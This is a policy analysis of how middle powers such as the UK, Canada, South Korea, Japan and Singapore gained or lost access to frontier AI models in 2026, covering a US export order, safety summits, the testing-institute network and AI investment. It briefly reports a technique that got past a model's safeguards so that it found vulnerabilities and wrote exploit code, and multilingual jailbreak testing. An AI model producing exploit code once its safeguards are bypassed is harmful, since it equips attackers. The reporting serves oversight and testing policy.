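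On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, access to its Mythos model. Canada's government got access through its Centre for Cyber Security, Solomon confirmed in BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model*. South Korea's internet security agency, KISA, also got access, as did Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, Reuters reported. Anthropic also agreed to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)).

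Glasswing members use Mythos for defence, and joining does not let a government help decide the model's safeguards. AISI is the only government body outside the United States known to have tested the safety of these models before release.

### Why did Washington cut off foreign users in June?

An executive order of 2 June set up a way for the US government to preview the most capable models before any other outsider. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, points out that the preview is voluntary and that a classified threshold determines which models it covers.

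A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and went on general sale, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing members. AISI had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

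On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that the order would take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

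Several explanations for the order are in circulation:

- Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic confirms as the trigger. The model found software vulnerabilities when they asked in a certain way, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one.
- The administration had asked Anthropic to hold the release back and failed, as an official told Axios' *Scoop*. The official also wanted time to strengthen the government's own systems.
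- The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) cites a report that a China-linked group had gained access to the model.
- Officials objected to SK Telecom's access because they alleged that the company had ties to China, according to *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*.

These could all be true, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details. South Korea's AI law played no part, but if the SK Telecom dispute did, then admitting one Korean company helped cause every country to lose access ten days later.

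Anthropic answered that weaker models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to lift the order. Export experts doubted that the order was legal, because customers use these models remotely and nobody ships anything abroad. Anthropic complied anyway, and the government withdrew the order before a court ruled on it.

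Britain asked for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. AISI's work on the restricted model did not lead to an exemption. It isn't public whether AISI kept a test copy while the order was in force.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages:

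- On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.
- On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models.
- On 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide. Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American organisations, and Anthropic was "coordinating" with the government on its foreign partners.

Anthropic no longer needed a licence by then, but it still sought the government's agreement before restoring foreigners' access to Mythos 5. This suggests that a government with the power to stop a release can sometimes influence the next one without a formal rule.

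### What did the US government get from the order?

The order led to a clear change in Anthropic's safeguards. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and applied the fix to users everywhere. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. American testers then tried the safeguards again. A repeated test of this kind would count as strong evidence of a middle power's influence.

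It is less clear whether the repair made anyone safer. Anthropic says the technique exposed only abilities that other models already had, and that the new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often. An American official told Axios that government testers had rejected Anthropic's first fixes, but Anthropic wrote that the Commerce Department's testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

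Anthropic also promised the US government expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to test them. No middle power has obtained anything comparable, and none could have used the same method, because none can stop an American company from serving its customers worldwide. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the US government approved (Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

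Chatham House objected in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) that blocking a model just before release doesn't slow the development of the next one, and that tighter restrictions won't fully stop the technology from spreading. Singapore's minister had similarly predicted in May that openly available models would match Mythos within months.

Asked in July, after the order, how Singapore would secure access, MDDI (2026) answered that export controls and geopolitics would keep shaping who gets frontier models. It said Singapore would use several providers and that most users don't need the newest model. This approach makes sense for a bank choosing software, but a safety institute can't test an unreleased model by using a different one.

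A future ban might also be harder to reverse. The June order hurt American customers too, because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreigners. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If developers build such controls, the next order could cut off foreigners alone, and American companies would have less reason to complain.

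### What happened to AISI's access in September?

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to a group of American organisations. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given it to American testing bodies but not to AISI, the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same weeks, so at first this looked like one company's choice.

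On 24 September, two days after Trump met Burnham, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first, "because they're American companies", and called this the policy for every new frontier model (Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request also covered Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September (Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

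American agencies could test a model first and still finish in time for AISI to start its own tests before the launch. How much time AISI would have depends on the testing framework, which the White House finalised in August but had not published when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request after lobbying by Narayan (Butcher 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access, and said the institute had access to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which was not available to the public (Japan Today, *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*).

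The 17 days usually given for this interruption are counted from the first newspaper report to the second. AISI had already gone 23 days without Mythos 5.1 when the first report appeared, so the gap for that model was 40 days. Nobody has said publicly when the White House first made its request, or whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in January Narayan declined to confirm which developers' models AISI had tested, because the British government gives no "running commentary".

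### Which governments had access, and when?

The table leaves out the period from 12 June to 1 July, when the order cut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 everywhere. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so Canada and South Korea may have kept access to Mythos Preview throughout. "Unknown" means no public account settles the matter.

| Jurisdiction | Rules for developers | April and May | Early June | September and October | Reason reported |
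|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Permissive | AISI tests Mythos Preview | AISI has tested Fable 5 before release | AISI denied Mythos 5.1 before release; early access restored in October | US wanted to test first; reversal followed lobbying |
| Japan | Permissive | US Treasury promises Mythos to government and companies | Unknown | Unknown | Talks with Bessent about bank security |
| South Korea | Strict on paper, no fines yet | None | KISA and three companies get Mythos | Unknown | Ministry's talks with Anthropic |
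| Canada | Permissive | None | Cyber centre gets Mythos Preview | Unknown | Joined Glasswing after talks with Anthropic |
| Singapore | Permissive | None | Unknown | No priority access to unreleased models | Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected partners |
| EU | Strict | None; Commission asks for Mythos | ENISA offered Mythos | ENISA gets Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but not Mythos 5.1 | Talks over secure handling |

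### Did law, skill, alliance or business decide it?

The strictness of a country's AI rules is a poor predictor of its access to new models. Among the permissive countries, the UK had Mythos first, while Singapore reported having no access. South Korea has a binding law and Canada doesn't, yet both joined Glasswing in the same expansion.

The EU got Mythos 5 five months after Anthropic announced the first version. OpenAI, which faces the same law, gave ENISA GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, so the Mythos delay is only weak evidence that strict law puts developers off. The comparison slightly favors OpenAI, because Astra was already public while Mythos was restricted. In June, a source blamed the Mythos delay on the arrangements for secure access, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic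 offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

EU law may even have helped ENISA get Mythos 5, which it received less than six weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. The Commission hasn't said whether the two are connected, and Anthropic had already agreed in principle in June, so the new powers can at most have sped up access.

Technical skill best explains AISI's early access. AISI had tested Anthropic's models since 2024, and it got access to Mythos nearly two months before Canada or South Korea did. But skill doesn't explain what happened in September, because AISI's testers were no less capable then than in April.

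The June list roughly matches US alliances. The UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea all have defence treaties with the United States, and all had received or been promised Mythos. Singapore has no such treaty and had received nothing. But ENISA had to wait until September even though most EU members belong to NATO, and the export order exempted no allies.

Commercial interest mattered to the companies. Japan's biggest banks and Samsung are attractive customers, and while the EU was pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos in May, OpenAI presented itself as an alternative by offering the Commission its own model (LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Yet Singapore, one of the heaviest users of Claude for its size, got no early access.

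Six cases are too few to separate the four explanations. If each explanation were a simple yes or no, there would be sixteen possible combinations, and six jurisdictions can cover at most six. The cases also aren't independent, since Canada and South Korea gained access through one decision by one company. Only the UK clearly had access to judge a model's safety, which is different from access to use it for defence.

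The UK lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June, although its AI law, its testers and its alliance had not changed. It regained early access in October, again without a new law, after the White House changed its position. A middle power can get earlier access than others through skill or good relations, but in 2026 the US government could cut off access for all of them.

### Does this make AISI's model unsafe to rely on?

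Keegan McBride, who directs technology policy at the Tony Blair Institute, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come". McBride considers any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. To Washington, foreign institutes that need early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

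The October reversal weakens McBride's argument somewhat, since British lobbying worked within weeks. But the White House can repeat the request at any time, so the reversal is weak evidence about the next two years. Britain's access to Google DeepMind's models may be more secure. The reported request named only OpenAI and Anthropic, and the model that Narayan chose to announce in October came from London-based DeepMind.

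Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more worried about safety than about Britain. He called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, excluding AISI makes it more likely that testers will miss a dangerous flaw, which would put Americans at risk too. A second tester also matters more when the first is close to politicians. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the American centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

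The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex reached the opposite conclusion to McBride, arguing that governments should make independent testing mandatory. An institute that depends on developers volunteering their models "has no teeth", he wrote. A British testing requirement would have made no difference in June, because handing over the model without a licence would have broken American rules. If the requirement applied only to models on sale in Britain, it might not have covered Mythos 5.1 either, because Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations.

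The case for a mandate is stronger for models like Opus 5.5, which Anthropic did release generally. The White House had only made a request, and a legal duty in Britain would have given Anthropic a reason to refuse that request, or at least to ask Washington for a compromise. But Anthropic could also have delayed the model's release in Britain.

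## What have the AI summits and the network of safety institutes achieved?

In September 2026 a White House request to two companies was enough to interrupt AISI's early access to new models. A government acting alone can do little in response to such a request. Since 2023 middle powers have tried to act together by hosting summits, linking their safety institutes and, in the autumn of 2026, signing joint statements on frontier AI.

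### What came out of Bletchley?

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The signatories included the United States, China and all five countries compared here. The declaration created no duties, and developers took more than two years to reliably keep the promise of pre-release testing they made at the summit.

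The summit also commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio. The full report, published in January 2025, gives governments without their own testers a shared summary of the evidence.

The British government's most useful move was to ask leading developers, a few days before the summit, to publish their safety policies. Six did, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The policies mostly described existing practice, but the next summit could build on them.

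### Did companies keep the promises they made in Seoul?

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four more joined later. The signatories included the main American developers and China's Zhipu AI. Cohere, Mistral, Naver and Samsung, all based in middle powers, also signed.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Each company chose its own thresholds, so two companies could keep the same promise while accepting very different risks.

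METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks. The eight that had not included Mistral and all three Chinese signatories. Naver and Cohere, the leading model developers in South Korea and Canada, were among the twelve.

The three companies that mattered most already had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind released one a few days before the summit. The British request before Bletchley may have hurried OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it can't have caused Anthropic's framework.

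The summit more plausibly influenced Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and xAI. The first four published their safety frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline. xAI published only a draft by the deadline and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish it until August.

Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The commitments did not prevent this, because they let each company set its own thresholds and change them later.

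Nobody enforced the commitments either. In August 2025 about sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking them by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring them. The commitments let companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, which made a breach hard to prove. The parliamentarians could only write an open letter, although their own government had co-hosted the summit.

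### Did later laws make the promise binding?

They did for the largest companies, through California's law, the EU's Code of Practice (for companies that signed it) and, from January 2027, the New York and Illinois laws.

None of these laws requires everything that companies promised in Seoul. California requires developers to follow the frameworks they write, but lets them decide whether to include a point at which work must stop. Smaller signatories are exempt because their revenue is below the limit.

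None of these rules comes from the summit's hosts. The UK has no such law, and South Korea's Article 32 does not require a published framework.

This is still the best example of a middle-power summit helping a practice to spread. Three companies already followed the practice, and the hosts got twenty to promise it. Legislators could then require it without asking the industry for anything new. The hosts' share of the credit is uncertain, because California could have copied Anthropic's framework directly.

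### How did the network of safety institutes begin?

At Seoul, ten countries and the EU also agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. This agreement led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. All five middle powers compared here were founding members, although South Korea's institute opened a week after the meeting.

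The United States hosted that meeting and chaired the network. The Biden administration wanted the institutes to agree on methods so that test results from one country would be meaningful in another. The Trump administration, which took office two months later, had different priorities. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

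That task was awkward for the American centre, the network's most important member, because several other members belonged to governments that had passed or were considering such regulation. The centre could still help them measure how well a model can hack, but it had little reason to help them decide what to forbid.

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" and "institutes" from the network's name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became coordinator. The new name describes the network's work accurately, since the members had mostly compared testing methods. It also made it easier for the US to stay in the network. But a body for measurement has no obvious reason to say when a result is unacceptable.

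### What did the joint tests find?

The institutes ran three joint exercises in the network's first year.

| Date | Led by | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, made-up answers, and performance in several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore (leaks and fraud) and the UK (hacking) | A mix of downloadable and closed models | AI agents |

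The first exercise was a pilot to see whether three institutes could give the same model the same test and get comparable answers. This is hard because a score can change with small choices, such as how the tester words the question, which computing service runs the model and how strictly the tester marks the reply.

The second exercise covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Participants from nine members, not including the United States, prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts. The prompts were requests for help with violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches of privacy or copyright infringement, or attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Both a language model and human reviewers judged whether each answer was safe.

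The safeguards varied in strength by language and kind of harm, and the human and automated judges did not always agree. The disagreement matters a great deal for small institutes, which can afford thousands of automated judgements but few human ones. If the automated judge is less reliable in Telugu than in English, it can miss problems in Telugu and make a model look safer than it is. The participants recommended culturally appropriate translations and clearer guidelines for reviewers.

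The third exercise tested agents. The same nine members took part, again without the United States. They studied the testing method more than the scores because testing agents was still new. An agent's result depends on how many attempts it gets, which tools it can use and when the tester stops it, so two institutes can run the same task and disagree about whether a model can do it.

No developer is known to have changed a model because of these exercises, which were not designed for that purpose. The first two tested models that anyone could download, so the institutes did not need developers' permission, but any fix could reach only later versions. The pilot also covered subjects far from the dangers that worry governments most. The exercises were useful because they produced a better method for testing models in languages that American developers may neglect. That method is probably worth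 more to the Japanese and Korean institutes than another memorandum.

### What did the coalitions of 2026 agree?

The summer's break-ins drew heads of government into a subject they had mostly left to ministers and officials. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the United Nations. Leaders and foreign ministers from twenty countries, including Canada and Singapore, signed it on the first day, as did the president of the European Commission. The UK, Japan and South Korea did not sign that day, though the statement stayed open to others.

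The signatories called on companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore a new international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and call states together when models crossed certain capability thresholds.

It is surprising that Canada and Singapore endorsed a text calling for "mandatory" testing, since neither requires any developer to test a model before release. The text addresses that demand to companies, so a government could sign it without promising a law. A developer could also point out that no signatory has the power to make testing mandatory in the United States.

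Norway and Finland followed the statement with the online leaders' meeting of 28 October, where Singapore's prime minister proposed the incident-sharing pilot.

The UK and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes that dates from May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work on compatible security standards, hold regular exchanges on the abilities and risks of frontier models, and share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They will only "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

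A coordinated evaluation would matter most to Canada, because AISI has access to models that the Canadian institute doesn't. The published terms leave open whether Canadian staff could ever examine those models. AISI would presumably need the developer's consent, and after September it would also want to know the US government's view. The Five Eyes channel is secure, but it is poorly suited to any finding that Britain and Canada wanted to keep from the Americans.

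On 12 November, Britain reached a looser agreement with Norway that also covers computing, defence and research. AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, will share best practice on testing. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the agreement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

### What did companies promise in Paris?

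The most substantial document of the autumn came from a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. Unlike the September call, its signatories included companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next morning, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK.

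OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere signed, as did several smaller companies. The Canadian list has a tenth company, Japan's Sakana AI, that the Dutch list lacks. Both texts name transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, and the Dutch version adds verification. It isn't public who asked for the addition.

The developers accepted several commitments that go beyond what they had promised in Seoul:

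- to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use
- to disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks
- to work on a governance structure with independent oversight

The first is the most interesting because it covers models still under test, to which the EU's AI Act may not apply. The July break-ins came from such models, and a company that can't stop one quickly has a problem whether or not the model is on sale.

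The wording on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". This lets companies that already work with AISI continue, but a company that has never admitted an outside tester could argue that it doesn't have to start.

The participants also promised to follow rigorous safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, at every stage of a model's life. The declaration therefore depends on domestic law. A French official can ask a signatory to follow the EU's rules, but the British, Canadian and Japanese governments have no binding standard for frontier models, so for now the commitment is of almost no use to them.

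Governments and developers also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a shared public repository, which would resemble the common evaluation summary that Christoph proposed. They were more cautious about incidents. They want to agree on how to classify them and to share warnings quickly, but will only explore whether a new mechanism would help.

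Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. The signatories did not agree on any shared limits on risk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

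Google has not signed the Paris text, although the UK has and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Google did sign the EU's Code of Practice, which is backed by a binding law. One company's choice is weak evidence, and Google could still sign the Paris text, but the contrast is what one would expect if developers took a voluntary commitment more seriously when a regulator could punish them whether or not they signed.

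### Which of the five countries joined each group?

The table covers the network's founding members, the first day's signatories of the September call, and the Dutch list for Paris.

| Country | Network, 2024 | September call, 2026 | Paris declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Korea | Yes | No | No |

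Only Canada joined all three. South Korea, the only one of the five countries with a binding law for frontier developers, signed neither of the 2026 statements. Both stayed open for signature, so this may reflect timing more than policy. The five have not yet signed a common demand on frontier developers.

On 23 November the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, which Finland's minister Lulu Ranne described as an answer to the September call. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, the main message was that AI should be human-centred and well governed, and that its benefits should be shared more evenly. Most UN members care about fairer sharing, but that is a different request from letting testers see a model before release. A larger coalition has more votes but probably less agreement about what to ask developers for.

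### Does acting together add leverage?

Several think tanks believe that middle powers can benefit from cooperating on AI. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate, and recommends that the UK help. Brookings concludes that no middle power alone can match American or Chinese AI, but that together they can preserve some technological independence. That independence concerns the choice of supplier, and middle powers could achieve it without changing how any developer tests a model.

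The argument that five countries with the same rule would have leverage over AI safety rests partly on their combined size, since a developer could satisfy all of them with one change to a model. They have about 290 million people, roughly two-thirds as many as the EU. But they would have to pass the laws first. The statements they have signed so far are voluntary and carry no penalties, however many of them a developer ignores.

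Pooled testing needs less political agreement. A developer that dislikes repeating similar tests for several governments might welcome one evaluation that all of them accept, and the institutes could divide the languages and risks among themselves. But getting access to the models is difficult. Of the five institutes, only AISI is known to have tested frontier models before release. The network therefore depends almost entirely on AISI for access, and when AISI lost its access in September, the others had none to share.

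Outside the EU, the institutes also have no power to act on a bad result, even if they share it with the network's nine other members.

The EU is a member, however, so other members could use the network to reach the one regulator with real powers. Suppose the Korean institute found that a model on sale would explain how to make a nerve agent when asked in Korean. It could send the evidence to the AI Office, which could press the developer to fix the model. If the same model is sold in South Korea and the EU, the fix would probably reach Korean users as well. The network's published work doesn't describe any such referral.

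Developers might show AISI less if its results could end up in a European investigation. The institutes could limit referrals to models already on the market, which would protect early access but mean acting late.

The role of the United States in these groups remains unsettled. The network has kept it as a member and now avoids the word "safety", while the Paris group wrote stronger commitments without it. If the G20 reached an agreement that included the United States during Britain's presidency in 2027, the terms would probably have to be closer to the network's than to those of the Paris text.

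## Do permissive rules attract AI investment, and does investment bring influence?

Ministers who choose light AI rules often hope to attract data centres, offices and start-up funding. Light rules would increase a country's influence over AI safety in this way only if they attracted money that strict rules would have driven away, and if the companies that invested gave the host government more say over safety as a result.

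### How much has each country attracted?

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* and *AI Index Report 2026* count private funding of AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Their totals include venture capital and private equity, but not what companies such as Microsoft spend on their own data centres. The figures per resident are the 2025 totals divided by population.

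| Country | Private AI investment, 2024 | Private AI investment, 2025 | Per resident, 2025 | Newly funded AI companies, 2024 | Newly funded AI companies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | $4.5bn | $5.9bn | about $85 | 116 | 172 |
| Canada | $2.9bn | $4.3bn | about $100 | 51 | 79 |
| Singapore | under $0.9bn | $1.8bn | about $300 | 39 | 49 |
| South Korea | $1.3bn | $1.8bn | about $35 | 52 | 59 |
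| Japan | $0.9bn | $1.1bn | about $9 | 42 | 56 |

Japan set out to be the most AI-friendly country in the world, but in 2025 it attracted the least private AI investment of the five countries, despite having the largest economy. Its AI law passed only in May of that year, so any effect would have been small so far, but Japan had already been permissive for years.

AI investment in South Korea grew by about a third in 2025, after the country passed its AI law but before the law took effect. That was faster than Japan's growth (a fifth), close to the UK's and slower than Canada's. Private AI investment worldwide more than doubled, mostly because of growth in the United States.

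South Korea did less well on the number of newly funded companies, which rose by 13 percent, compared with 26 percent in Singapore, 33 percent in Japan and about 50 percent in the UK and Canada. Investors may have become more cautious about new Korean companies once they knew a law was coming. But South Korea would have needed only ten more companies to match Japan's growth, so the difference could easily be chance.

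### What happened to the big data-centre projects?

Companies announce much larger sums for data centres, often years before they spend the money. Some totals also include money already spent, such as the C$19 billion for Canada that Microsoft announced in December 2025, which covers 2023 to 2027. Only about half of the $30 billion Microsoft announced for the UK is capital spending.

The table lists the main announcements and office openings alongside each country's legal changes. It is incomplete, and none of the sums measures money spent.

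| Country | Legal change | Large projects announced | Known progress or setbacks | OpenAI and Anthropic offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI bill delayed in 2025, absent from the government's plans in May 2026 | Microsoft, $30bn by 2028; OpenAI's Stargate UK (both September 2025) | OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026; Microsoft left the Loughton site in October 2026 | Both in London before 2024 |
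| South Korea | Act passed December 2024, in force January 2026 | Amazon and SK Group, about 7 trillion won in Ulsan (June 2025) | Construction began in August 2025 | OpenAI, September 2025; Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Japan | Promotion law passed May 2025 | Amazon, 2.26 trillion yen by 2027 (January 2024); Microsoft, $2.9bn over two years (April 2024) | Amount spent unknown | OpenAI, April 2024; Anthropic, October 2025 |
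| Singapore | No law for developers | Amazon, S$12bn by 2028 (May 2024) | Amount spent unknown | OpenAI, announced October 2024; Anthropic, October 2026 |
| Canada | AI bill lapsed January 2025 | Microsoft, C$19bn for 2023 to 2027; Meta, C$13bn in Alberta | Amount spent unknown | None known |

The South Korean row fits poorly with the idea that a binding law deters companies. Amazon and SK Group announced their data centre, and OpenAI opened its Seoul office, after the National Assembly had passed the Act. Anthropic opened in Seoul five months after the Act took effect. It opened in Singapore later, even though Singapore has no such law and uses Claude unusually heavily for its size.

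Britain's experience shows that a permissive approach to AI safety does not guarantee investment. OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale had planned to install 8,000 advanced chips in north-east England, with room to grow to 31,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reports that the plan rested on a memorandum of understanding with the government. OpenAI paused the plan on 9 April 2026.

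Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would proceed when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. The Next Web reports that the complaint about regulation concerned copyright, and Britain had no law on frontier safety for OpenAI to object to, so the statement doesn't show that safety law deterred the investment. Bloomberg also notes that OpenAI was cutting its spending plans before selling shares to the public, so it might have paused the project anyway.

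The second setback was in Loughton, Essex, where Nscale is planning a £2 billion data centre. Microsoft was to be the main tenant but pulled out in October, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale's Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave no reason, and that Nscale had been due to open the site in 2027 but was told it wouldn't have enough power until the 2030s. Nscale says it remains committed to the project (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*).

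### Did investment in South Korea fall after the law took effect?

Venture investment in South Korea rose, at least at first. The Korea Times' *Korea's venture investments touch new high in H1* (2026) reports government figures showing that all venture investment reached a record 8.87 trillion won in the first half of 2026, up 54.3 percent on a year earlier. Kim Seong-yun's *Third-Quarter Venture Investment Hits a Record 12.6 Trillion Won* (2026) reports that the government's total for the first three quarters was also a record, up 28.4 percent to 12.6 trillion won.

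Those two figures imply that growth stopped in the summer. Subtracting the first half leaves about 3.8 trillion won for July to September 2026, roughly 8 percent less than the 4.1 trillion won or so invested in the same months of 2025. Figures from The VC, a private tracker that counts deals differently, imply a rise of about 9 percent for July to October (Yam News for the first half; Nam, 2026, *Korea's AI startup funding boom benefits select few*, for the first ten months). By either count, growth slowed sharply after June. The law is an unlikely cause, because it had been in force throughout the record first half and the government had fined nobody.

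AI did better than the rest of the market. Yam News reports that South Korean AI and robotics companies raised 2.7 trillion won in the first half, nearly six times as much as a year earlier. But AI investment was booming worldwide. EY's *Global AI investment hits record $430 billion in first half of 2026* (2026) found that AI venture deals in those six months were worth far more than the $254 billion for all of 2025. South Korea's share of the six-month total was well under one percent. A boom on this scale could hide a moderate loss of investment caused by regulation.

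Nam also reports that the share of investment going to companies that build AI services fell from 54.3 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in the first six months of 2026, while the share going to chip and model developers rose from 25.6 to 60.2 percent. A burdensome law might produce this shift, because the Act's labelling duties apply to services but not to chip companies.

However, Nam's industry sources give a different reason. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra can now do what many separate applications used to do, and AI makes it easier for rivals to copy the rest. Both would happen without any Korean law. Comparing AI service start-ups in South Korea with those in Japan over the same months would help separate the two explanations.

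Investment also went to fewer companies. The top ten received 74.5 percent of it (Jang Yu-mi, 2026, *AI Investment Flocks to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October the chip designer FuriosaAI alone raised a quarter of all the venture money in the country. With funding this concentrated, one large deal can reverse a year's trend, so small changes in these totals are weak evidence about policy.

### What else decides where the money goes?

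Electricity mattered more than AI law at both stalled British sites. Access to chips depends largely on US policy. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* describes the Biden administration's rules, which divided countries into three tiers with different limits on buying advanced chips. Singapore was in the second tier and the other four countries compared here were in the first. A country's AI law would not have moved it up a tier, and the Trump administration scrapped the rules in 2025.

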